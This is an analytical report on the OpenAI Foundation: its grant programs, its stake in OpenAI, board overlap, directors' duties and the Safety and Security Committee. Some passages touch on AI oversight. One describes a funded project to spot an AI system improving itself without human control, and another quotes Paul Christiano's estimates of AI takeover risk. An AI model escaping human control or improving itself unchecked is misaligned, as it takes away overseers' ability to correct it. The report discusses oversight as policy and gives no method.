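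### What critics said, and how the Foundation answered

In January 2026, Chronicle of Philanthropy asked nonprofit leaders about the first grants. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called them "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with OpenAI's resources. Joseph Tomás McKellar, whose organizing network PICO California had received $450,000 with few conditions, said the grants "should only be the beginning". Catherine Bracy of TechEquity described the Foundation as a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

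Howard criticized the size of the Foundation's giving, and the Foundation has since addressed part of that criticism. Two months later it promised at least $1 billion, and by December it had approved about 24 times its total for 2025. Its giving is still a tiny proportion of its wealth. If it gives $1 billion a year, it gets richer whenever its shares rise by more than about 0.4 percent a year. Giving more would not address Bracy's objection, which is to the company's influence over the Foundation.

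OpenAI didn't respond when the Chronicle asked how much it expected to give each year relative to its assets. It has generally said that the Foundation is new and that its capacity to give will grow with the company. In the March update, Taylor wrote that the work was "just beginning" and that the Foundation would "quickly ramp up". According to Eastmoney, a spokesperson told reporters in December only that the shares would support the Foundation's mission.

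### Holding or selling

The Foundation has to decide how fast to sell its shares and how fast to give away money, and the two speeds can differ. It could sell shares today, put the proceeds in government bonds and spend them over ten years. So some good reasons for giving slowly don't justify keeping the stock.

The need to hire staff is one of them. In June the Foundation still had no executive director, and its first program heads had started only a few months earlier. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health program, oversaw more than $500 million in grants at his previous employer, Coefficient Giving. This is a strong record, but the 5 percent minimum would require the Foundation to give away more than 16 times that amount every year. A new organization that tried to give that much immediately would probably waste a lot of the money. The Foundation could still sell shares while it hires.

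The best argument for holding the shares is that their value may grow, which Taylor was counting on when the recapitalization closed. So far he has been right. Shares worth $1 billion at the closing were worth more than $2 billion by November 2026, so any stock the Foundation sold immediately would have raised less than half as much for grants as the same stock sold in November.

Future growth may be slower, and even fast growth doesn't always justify waiting. Suppose the share price rises 12 percent a year. A holding worth $1 billion today would be worth $1.76 billion in five years, so waiting makes sense if $1.76 billion of grants in 2031 would do more good than $1 billion now. That could be true of some medical research, although the delay would harm people with the disease. It is much less likely to be true of a project to test whether the AI models of 2028 can help someone build a biological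 weapon, because by 2031 those models would have been in use for years.

The forum post *$1 billion is not enough; OpenAI Foundation must start spending* argued that if OpenAI expects AGI within about five years, the Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade, which would mean tens of billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's leaders can't easily dismiss this argument, because Taylor presented the recapitalization as a way to get the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. The argument supports early spending on AI resilience better than it supports spending the whole stake. If AGI arrives and goes well, there will still be sick and poor people to help, and the Foundation might have far more money to help them.

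The post also argued that the Foundation should sell now if OpenAI's value is about to fall. But nobody knows in advance when a price is inflated, and the shares have risen by roughly half since the post appeared, in the same week as the March promise. Even without expecting a crash, almost any financial adviser would tell a charity not to keep nearly all of its wealth in one company, because a single failure could end its work. Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that monitors the restructuring, is preparing to press the Foundation to diversify for this reason.

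OpenAI's shares would have to fall by about 91 percent from their November value before the Foundation's stake was worth less than its $25 billion pledge. The Foundation could have trouble funding the pledge sooner than that, because private shares tend to be hard to sell when prices are falling. A drop in the share price is a much greater risk to any giving beyond the pledge.

Those who favor holding the shares also worry that large sales would push down the price or suggest that OpenAI's owners had lost confidence. This risk would be serious if the Foundation tried to sell most of its stake quickly, but smaller if it sold gradually on a published schedule, because investors could see that the sales were paying for grants. Stock worth $8.35 billion is less than 1 percent of the company, and employees and early investors already sell shares without causing alarm. As a public charity, the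 Foundation would normally owe no tax on the gain. It would also keep its right to appoint the company's directors.

To cover the whole pledge, the Foundation would need to sell about 9 percent of its shares, or 2 percent of the company. It could do this over a year or two after an IPO and still keep more than 90 percent of any future growth in its current stake. Its AI resilience budget would then no longer depend on OpenAI's share price. The financial case for selling at least this much seems strong, but the Foundation has not announced any plan to do so.

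## What the Foundation funds under AI resilience and its other programs

By early November 2026 the Foundation had announced grants and programs worth about $900 million. It has named every recipient for some of them and none for others, including the entire AI resilience program.

| Program | Announced | Amount | Recipients named | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | June 2026 | More than $130 million, then being finalized | None | Four areas, with no published split between them |
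| AI for Alzheimer's | April 2026 | More than $100 million | Collaborators include the Arc Institute, the Institute for Protein Design, UCSF and EvE Bio | Research at six institutions |
| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | More than $125 million | University of North Carolina ($40 million), OpenADMET and CTD Commons, as examples | Data broadly open to researchers |
| Jobs and economic futures | May 2026 | $250 million to start | None | Grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own projects |
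| People-First AI Fund, first round | December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organizations | Unrestricted |
| People-First AI Fund, second wave | By June 2026 | $9.5 million | Five health organizations and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism | Support for work that uses AI |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | October 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | Mostly unrestricted; any AI product or none |
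| Weather forecasts for small farmers | Summer 2026 | $60 million | Six organizations, including the University of Chicago and Digital Green | Three-year goal of reaching 100 million farmers |
| Cities Deliver, with the Rockefeller Foundation | October 2026 | $50 million between them | None by early November; applications open until 29 November | $500,000 to $2 million per grant |

The $900 million also includes $100 million for health outcomes. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju opened a program for charities and other civil society groups with that money. The total also includes the full $50 million for cities, which is a combined figure for the two foundations.

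### Health, jobs and community grants

Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* describes five lines of work under the Foundation's medical grants. One, with the Arc Institute, exposes small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue to different combinations of risk factors and trains AI models on the results, to find out which causes of the disease are worth targeting. Another uses AI to design drug molecules and tests them in the lab. The others cover shared data, better ways to detect the disease, and tests of treatments whose patents have expired, such as a shingles vaccine. Companies have little reason to pay for trials of a drug that anyone can copy, so a charity's money can make a difference there.

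In September, Mahajan and Trefethen announced a second program in *Public Data for Health* (2026), for datasets that no single institution has enough reason to pay for. OpenADMET will produce data on how the body absorbs and distributes potential drugs, since problems with either are a common reason drugs fail in trials. CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the files of failed drug programs, including companies' letters to and from the US drug regulator. The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumor cells, so that researchers can design better personalized cancer vaccines. The university's $40 million grant (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026) is about a third of the program's announced total.

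In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba committed $250 million, the largest single sum, to measuring AI's effect on the economy, supporting workers through the disruption, and developing new ways to share the gains. They expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026.

The People-First AI Fund supports local charities. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the fund's first open call and about 7 percent got a grant. The second wave of grants went to groups such as Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Lenfest, which will train local reporters to use AI. The 2026 grantees include legal aid groups, arts organizations and newsrooms in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant was about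 $307,000.

Two newer programs extend this work abroad. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* explains that AI has made accurate local weather forecasts much cheaper to produce, so countries that couldn't afford supercomputers can now offer farmers these forecasts. Cities Deliver, which the Rockefeller Foundation announced on 14 October, will fund nonprofits that help city governments use AI in public services.

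### The case for AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, heads the AI resilience program. In his June 2026 essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI with fire and electricity, which people made safe gradually and by many means. After fires destroyed cities, people built with fire-resistant materials, laid networks of hydrants and set up professional fire departments. Electricity killed workers and passers-by until engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, and independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories began to test products. Zaremba argues that AI needs a similar set of protections within years instead of decades.

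He chose four areas to start with. In biosecurity, he favors defenses that work against any germ, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, because people could misuse AI to create many different biological threats. In cybersecurity, he wants to help organizations that matter to society but can't afford the protection large companies have. He also plans to fund independent research on how AI affects young people, which he hopes will lead to safety standards for any AI product.

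The fourth area, AI model safety, concerns whether the models themselves are truthful and reliable, and whether people can keep control of them. Zaremba notes that AI companies already spend heavily on this, but he thinks the problem is too important to leave to them. He calls for independent institutions to evaluate model safety, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely, and further progress in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Taylor's March outline of the program also included "independent testing and evaluations" and stronger industry standards, but it didn't list cybersecurity as a separate area.

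Zaremba also says OpenAI's early team believed that whether AI benefited society would depend mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle".

### Should society adapt, or should developers change?

Resilience means the ability to withstand a shock, so a program with that name can seem to assume the shock will come. OpenAI and its competitors keep building more powerful models, while hospitals, water utilities and parents prepare for the consequences. If a new OpenAI model would make it easier to design a pathogen, governments could stock up on masks and air filters, or OpenAI could hold the model back. Holding it back would cost OpenAI sales, while the stockpiling would cost it almost nothing. Someone who sees the program this way could read Zaremba's change of mind as a shift from the developer's duties to everyone else's.

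The model safety strand answers this objection well. Independent evaluators could give developers strong reasons to change their models, and public infrastructure could show whether developers had kept their promises. Zaremba also wants the research on young people to guide how companies design their products. His historical examples include changes by manufacturers too, since insulation and circuit breakers are parts of the electrical system itself.

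The Foundation also has a good reason to fund the other strands. OpenAI controls only its own models, so even if it held back every dangerous one, an attacker could still use a competitor's model or one that anyone can download. Masks and well-protected water systems help no matter whose model the attacker used.

Whether the reply succeeds in practice depends on how much money goes to model safety and who receives it. Underwriters Laboratories shows why the funder also matters. Fire insurers paid for its early work in the 1890s. They lost money when faulty wiring burned a building down, so they had good reason to want strict tests. The Foundation is in nearly the opposite position, because it owns a large part of OpenAI, one of the companies that make AI models.

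*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports that Zaremba was using *House on Fire*, an epidemiologist's memoir of the campaign that eradicated smallpox, as a guidebook for the program. The campaign is a useful example for biosecurity but less useful for model safety, because the Foundation owns shares in a company that develops AI models, and the smallpox campaign had no comparable conflict of interest.

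### Where did the $130 million go?

Zaremba wrote in June that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, "to be shared publicly soon". By 5 November the Foundation had published no list of them. Its news page showed ten items on that date, going back to about mid-June. They covered grants for health data, farmers, cities and community groups, but none for AI resilience. In October, the AI resilience link on the Foundation's home page still led to Zaremba's essay.

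So the public can't tell how much of the $130 million went to model safety, or whether any of it went to an organization that could examine OpenAI. No spending on either has been confirmed, but the real amounts could be large. An equal split between the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, though nothing suggests that the Foundation split the money equally.

Even a figure for model safety wouldn't show how much went to oversight. That category would include both grants to develop alignment methods that OpenAI would be glad to adopt and grants to test OpenAI's models and publish the failures. An informative list would need to describe each project and state whether the grantee can publish without the Foundation's approval.

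The delay may be innocent, since contracts take time and some biosecurity groups prefer not to advertise their work. But a funder can publish a name and an amount while keeping sensitive details private. The Foundation also named several collaborators on its Alzheimer's program while it was still finalizing those grants, so unfinished paperwork doesn't fully explain why it has named nobody here. Its 2026 tax return should eventually list American organizations that received more than $5,000.

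Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a grant-search site, lists grants from OpenAI's nonprofit to the Center for AI Safety in 2024 and 2025, before the program existed. The center does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI, so these grants would show that the nonprofit has supported at least one group that might publish unwelcome conclusions. The evidence is weak because Kindora attributes its 2025 data to a tax form for private foundations, and the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity.

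### Which grants could hurt OpenAI?

One way to sort the grants is by whether each would help or hurt OpenAI's business if it achieved everything the Foundation hopes for.

| Effect of success on OpenAI's business | Programs | Announced amount |
|---|---|---|
| Probably helps | People-First AI Fund, Cities Deliver, civil society grants for health | $250 million |
| Makes little difference | AI for Alzheimer's, Public Data for Health, forecasts for farmers | $285 million |
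| Could help or threaten, depending on the recipients | AI resilience, jobs and economic futures | $380 million |

None of the recipients described in the Foundation's announcements clearly belongs in a fourth row, for work that would threaten OpenAI. Redwood Research would belong there. It investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, and its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The Foundation may be funding similar work, but the two programs most likely to do so are in the third row, and neither had named a recipient by early November.

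The sorting roughly measures financial interest and doesn't show anyone's motives. A donor with no OpenAI stock might well choose the same Alzheimer's projects. Several programs are also hard to classify.

The People-First AI Fund encourages charities to use AI, but its rules don't favor ChatGPT, so it is less of a marketing exercise than it sounds. The OpenAI Foundation required applicants to show a "genuine interest" in learning about or using AI, but promised that their choice of provider would not affect the decision (*Committing to communities*, 2026). Nearly all the grants are unrestricted, so grantees can spend the money on any part of their work and can use a competitor's product or no AI at all.

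Direct sales to these charities would hardly matter to OpenAI anyway. If the 163 grantees spent 5 percent of their grants on ChatGPT, OpenAI would receive $2.5 million, which it earns in about half an hour. The indirect benefits could be larger. When people start using AI, many will try the best-known product first, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1 billion. Grants to respected local organizations also create goodwill, which may help OpenAI as it faces new regulation. These effects are difficult to measure, but they all favor OpenAI, so the fund belongs in the first row.

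The fund won't do much for oversight. Centers and programs inside larger institutions, including academic research centers, are ineligible, and most applicants must have budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. These rules are sensible for a community fund, but they exclude many of the places where people study AI companies. Local newsrooms are a partial exception, because a newsroom with an unrestricted grant could investigate OpenAI, or a data center in its own town, without asking the Foundation's permission.

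The public health data program is also hard to classify, because the new datasets could make biology models more useful, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI offers that model to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. But academic scientists who never pay OpenAI can use the same data, as can its competitors, so the program fits better in the second row. If the Alzheimer's grants led to a treatment, OpenAI would get good publicity, since Trefethen presents the disease as a test of what AI can do for human health, but most of the benefit would go to patients.

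The jobs program contains the best public evidence that the Foundation is willing to fund ideas that could cost OpenAI money. Siddarth and Zaremba want to study and test higher taxes on capital and on unusually large profits, as well as public wealth funds that would share the proceeds. If OpenAI became as profitable as its investors hope, it would be an obvious target for these taxes. They also want to measure whether the value AI creates goes to workers, customers or company owners, which might produce findings that OpenAI dislikes.

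Still, a tax on the whole industry is easier for OpenAI to accept than a damaging report about its latest model. Its competitors would pay the tax too, and it would take years to pass, while a report could drive customers to them within days. So even a generous jobs program would be little evidence of how the Foundation treats work aimed at OpenAI in particular.

Grants under AI resilience affect OpenAI's interests in different ways. Better masks and outbreak detection would make it less dangerous to release powerful models, so biosecurity grants probably help OpenAI a little. Cybersecurity grants also help if grantees spend them on AI tools. Research on how AI affects young people could reassure parents, or it could find that chatbots harm teenagers and lead to strict age limits. Nobody can know in advance whether that research will help or hurt OpenAI, so the researchers' freedom to publish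 what they find matters a great deal.

Independent evaluation is the clearest threat to OpenAI, although customers may trust a product more after an outside laboratory has tested it, and good results would help OpenAI compete. The financial conflict is greatest when an evaluator finds that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than others, or that no company should release models of a certain kind. Neither the Foundation's March outline nor Zaremba's essay rules out funding such an evaluator.

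### The company's own programs

OpenAI Group runs programs that are easy to confuse with the Foundation's, because both organizations use the word "resilience" and offer help with cybersecurity and biosecurity. But the Foundation pays for its grants with a charity's assets, while a company can also use a program for the public good to win customers.

The largest example is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion commitment announced in September. The Foundation promised to invest the same amount over a whole year, while OpenAI aims to have users consume its commitment within six months. The company is mainly offering subsidized access to Daybreak, its own line of cybersecurity models and products, along with training and technical support. Water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits have priority. They can use Daybreak to find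 weaknesses in old software and test repairs.

The subsidized access could be extremely valuable to a small water utility with no security staff. But it isn't comparable to $1 billion in grants, because recipients can't spend the credits on a competitor's tool or another employee. OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that expressing interest doesn't guarantee funding or access. It didn't explain whether the $1 billion is the normal price of the access or the size of the discount. The program probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, because software companies usually charge more than it costs them to serve one more customer.

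OpenAI also stands to benefit commercially. A week after the announcement, it offered all verified US government bodies Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work, at half price. The more specialized Daybreak Red stayed at the standard price. An organization that builds its defenses around a subsidized product may well keep paying for it when the subsidy ends.

The company's support for biosecurity takes a similar form. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic together contributed up to £200 million more. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies gave credits and model access instead of cash.

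OpenAI's cash grants are much smaller. In August, OpenAI announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for 14 policy projects, which it chose from more than 400 responses. The average project gets about $71,000 in cash. The grants support people who want to test, challenge or build on proposals that OpenAI published in April. The Tax Foundation, for example, will study how governments should raise money if AI reduces income from wages.

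One of these projects could lead to limits on OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without human control, and propose when developers and governments should respond. But a grant of this size is a small risk for OpenAI, and the project proposes general rules without judging any particular company.

In October OpenAI pledged $5 million to support mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. The pledge is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a funder of mathematics and science, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI is helping to pay for work that it partly created, because it had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written with AI that human experts then had to check. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to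 solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics' complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

The company also funds some outside safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a global fund for alignment research. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a six-month fellowship that began in September and gives outside researchers stipends and access to OpenAI's models. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) mentions another $2 million from the company for research on mental health. These sums are small next to $130 million, but so far the company has disclosed more about its outside safety grants than the Foundation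 has about its own.

The Foundation's work may become harder to separate from OpenAI Group's. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job on the AI resilience team for someone who will buy or rent computing power and manage a partnership with OpenAI Group. The partnership would cover access to models, computing power and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge. Researchers who study AI need all of these, so the Foundation has a good reason to arrange access.

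If OpenAI provides credits for free, grantees will depend on the company for tools they need in their research. If the Foundation pays for the credits, part of its grant money will return to OpenAI as revenue. For instance, if a $10 million grant included $4 million of OpenAI credits, the grantee would have only $6 million to spend as it chose. The Foundation could make such arrangements much easier to judge by reporting cash and credits separately for each grant.

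## Who decides on the grants and what duties bind them

The Foundation has not published how it approves grants, but its announcements show who is involved. Zaremba runs the AI resilience program, Trefethen runs life sciences, and Anna Makanju runs the work with charities and other civil society groups. Once the Foundation has an executive director, senior staff will report to that person, who will report to the board. Taylor announced the search in March 2026, but the headlines on the Foundation's home page that autumn did not mention an appointment.

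Many large foundations let staff approve small grants, while the board votes on big ones or sets a yearly budget. The Foundation hasn't disclosed whether it works this way. If Zaremba can spend his budget freely, he could pay a laboratory to test OpenAI's models without any of the company's directors seeing the proposal. If the board votes on every grant, Altman may have a vote on whether to pay people who look for faults in his company's products.

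The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked in January what formal process the Foundation had for making grants, and OpenAI didn't respond. Outsiders also don't know whether company employees see applications or whether the Foundation records its reasons for rejecting applicants.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The Foundation had eight directors at the closing, and three more joined in 2026. In July it announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies, would join both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. It has announced no departures, so it probably now has eleven directors.

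| Director | Background | Votes on the company's board? | On the Safety and Security Committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs the AI startup Sierra | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
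| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, now part of BlackRock | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | No |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the financial company BNY | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer only | Chair |
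| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, observer only | Yes |

The committee memberships come from Inside Philanthropy's June profiles and the announcement of Christiano's appointment, so the table may miss a later change.

The attorneys general gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined on 9 September. His appointment meets Delaware's condition that there be at least two such directors (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

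California's condition is less clear. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the committee's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also wrote that a second director would "transition" to that role. Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" referred to the directors at that time, one of them should have left the company's board, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that anyone did. The Attorney General may be content with a new director from outside, who is arguably a better safeguard than an existing one who changes roles.

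The appointments barely reduced the overlap between the boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards at the closing, and nine of its eleven do now. Those nine could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, on any grant.

Christiano has criticized the industry in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he doesn't think AI companies, including OpenAI, are on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year. By November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, and he said of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A director mainly concerned about OpenAI's share price would be unlikely to say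 this. But he joined to help oversee safety, and neither he nor the Foundation has described a role for him in grantmaking.

### Three kinds of conflict

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, works better for some conflicts of interest than for others.

| Source of the conflict | Example | Does recusal help? |
|---|---|---|
| A director's own shares or business ties | A proposed grantee plans to investigate a company that the director runs | Yes, the other directors can decide |
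| A director's duties to two boards | The grant would pay for tests that could delay a product the company's board wants to release | Only a little, because nine of eleven directors would have to step aside |
| The Foundation's dependence on OpenAI's share price | A damaging report would leave the Foundation with less to give away | No, because every director is responsible for the same budget |

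Several directors have business interests that could create conflicts of interest. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, but he has stakes in some 400 other companies, some of which may buy from or sell to OpenAI. Taylor runs an AI startup, and Ogunlesi made his career investing in infrastructure, which AI companies need in huge quantities. OpenAI described every director at the closing except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain was concerned that some of them had ties to OpenAI, through other organizations, that could bias their judgment.

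Directors can also have ties to possible grantees. Kolter works at a university that does research on AI safety, Christiano founded a nonprofit that does the same, and Nakasone founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. These ties are more likely to lead to an undeserved grant than to an undeserved refusal. Recusal works for all of these ties because each affects only one director.

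The board has had a conflict-of-interest policy for years. It issued a new one in 2024, when Altman rejoined the board after an investigation into his dismissal, as *OpenAI's Sam Altman returns to board after investigation* reported. The Foundation doesn't appear to have published its current policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers grants or program staff, or who decides that someone has a conflict. Charities report on their annual tax form whether they have a written policy and how they enforce it, but the form doesn't require them to release the text.

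Recusal is much less practical for directors who serve on both boards than it is for Christiano in his other job. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which he can do because the center has other staff for that work. If the Foundation applied the same rule to directors with a role at OpenAI Group, only Kolter and Christiano could vote on a grant to test OpenAI's models. The two of them could make such decisions and would be well qualified to do so, but the Foundation hasn't announced such an arrangement.

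Even Kolter and Christiano would have to consider the Foundation's finances. At November's valuation, a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the Foundation about $2.8 billion that it could otherwise spend on medical research. If either stepped aside, a replacement would face the same choice.

### Staff who came from OpenAI

Three of the five senior staff whom Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. Zaremba co-founded it, Makanju was its vice president of global impact, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member. The other two, Trefethen and chief financial officer Robert Kaiden, came from elsewhere.

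There are good reasons to hire such people. Someone who has helped build advanced models will probably be better at telling a useful safety test from a useless one. Zaremba has also publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models, according to Inside Philanthropy. Such testing would expose OpenAI's models to scrutiny from its competitors. But a program head may find it hard to fund an investigation of former colleagues, especially one that could embarrass them.

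Any OpenAI shares they still own would make this harder. Technology startups usually pay early employees partly in equity, and current and former employees owned a large part of OpenAI at the closing. The Foundation doesn't appear to have disclosed whether its staff hold OpenAI shares or have to sell them. A hypothetical program head with $100 million of stock would lose $1 million if the price fell 1 percent. Altman has no equity, so he would lose nothing directly.

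Recusal is awkward here too, because if Zaremba owned shares and stepped aside from every grant that might affect OpenAI, he would have to give up much of the model safety work he was hired to lead. Someone without shares would have to take it over. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, may also have received equity. Neither he nor the Foundation mentioned any equity when he joined.

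### What the directors owe, and to whom

Directors of a charity owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for its benefit. These include a duty of loyalty, which means putting the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests and anyone else's, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. The California agreement applies both duties to the Foundation's directors and also requires them to act in support of the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

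Because OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance competing interests, and Delaware law gives them wide discretion in doing so. If they are informed and have no personal interest in the outcome, a court will accept almost any balance that a sensible person could approve.

OpenAI accepted an exception for safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The same rule applies to the Safety and Security Committee's decisions.

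| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| How to price ChatGPT, or which laws to lobby for | OpenAI Group's board and executives | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | OpenAI Group, subject to the Safety and Security Committee's approval | Only the mission |
| Whether to fund an outside evaluator | The Foundation's board or staff | The mission, with no specific rule about the share price |

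The duty of loyalty requires the Foundation's directors to serve the mission and not the shareholders. This doesn't settle whether they should approve a grant that could lower the value of the Foundation's stake, because the Foundation is itself a shareholder and spends its wealth on the mission. Suppose a director expects a $10 million evaluation to reduce the value of the stake by $2.8 billion. She could honestly argue that $2.8 billion of medical research would do humanity more good than the evaluation. She could also conclude that a real danger in OpenAI's models matters far more than the money.

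The safety rule settles this question for model releases. When the committee decides whether to halt a release, it can't consider shareholders' financial interests, which on a plain reading include the Foundation's own. The agreements contain no similar rule for grants. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the safety rule also doesn't explicitly cover other matters on which commercial interests may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

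It would also be very hard to prove that a director had breached a duty by refusing a grant. Courts generally defer to directors who act in good faith, and a foundation can nearly always find a respectable reason to prefer another applicant. Tax law wouldn't help much either. It restricts what a charity may pay its insiders and bars it from substantially serving private interests, but it doesn't dictate which worthy applicants a charity chooses.

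### The Safety and Security Committee

This committee gives the Foundation its most direct power over the company's products. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can demand extra precautions or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.

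Two of the committee's four known members, D'Angelo and Nakasone, also vote on the company's board. The full extent of the committee's authority is unclear because the agreement refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. The group also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and outside experts.

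OpenAI has not described any power that gives the committee a role in grantmaking. Independent evaluators would still be useful to the committee, since its members otherwise have to rely heavily on the company's own account of its models. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the Foundation's AI resilience program could pay evaluators to do that verification.

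### Does control depend on the size of the stake?

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the right to appoint the company's directors. Because the Foundation holds that stock, the company also needs its written approval to change the company's stated mission, sell the company, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation has this veto however few ordinary shares it owns.

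The ordinary shares do matter for removing directors. The Foundation can remove any director by a vote of its own board. The company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

When the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, its opponents would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining shares to remove a director it supported. This assumes that each share has one vote and that the two-thirds threshold for removal applies to all shares. They would need 86 percent of the rest if the Foundation held 22.5 percent, and 74 percent if it sold down to 10 percent. Selling shares would weaken the Foundation's protection somewhat, but the Foundation alone would still choose the replacements for any directors removed.

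Critics have questioned whether the Foundation uses this power for the mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, though his return five days later supports Weissman's broader point. Not For Private Gain argued that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's voting rights would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk.

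### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California agreement has 28 clauses, and Delaware secured many of the same commitments. The table covers those most relevant to the Foundation's independence, conflicts of interest, resources and duty to give notice.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What this means for grants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The safety committee's chair does not sit on the company's board | Protects safety decisions; gives the chair no special say over grants |
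| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff, models, research and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge | Could help grantees, if the Foundation may share the access |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Leaves these directors in a small minority |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent, in the judgment of the company's board | Sets no such rule for the Foundation's board |
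| 16 | OpenAI has "robust" conflict-of-interest policies | Sets no minimum content and doesn't mention grants |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Requires no report from the Foundation on its giving |
| 18 | Foundation directors on the board's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the Attorney General twice a year | Gives the Attorney General a chance to ask about grants |
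| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a loss of its Class N rights or a move out of California | Requires no notice of grants, sales of ordinary shares or changes in payout |
| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training on their duties | Covers loyalty in general |

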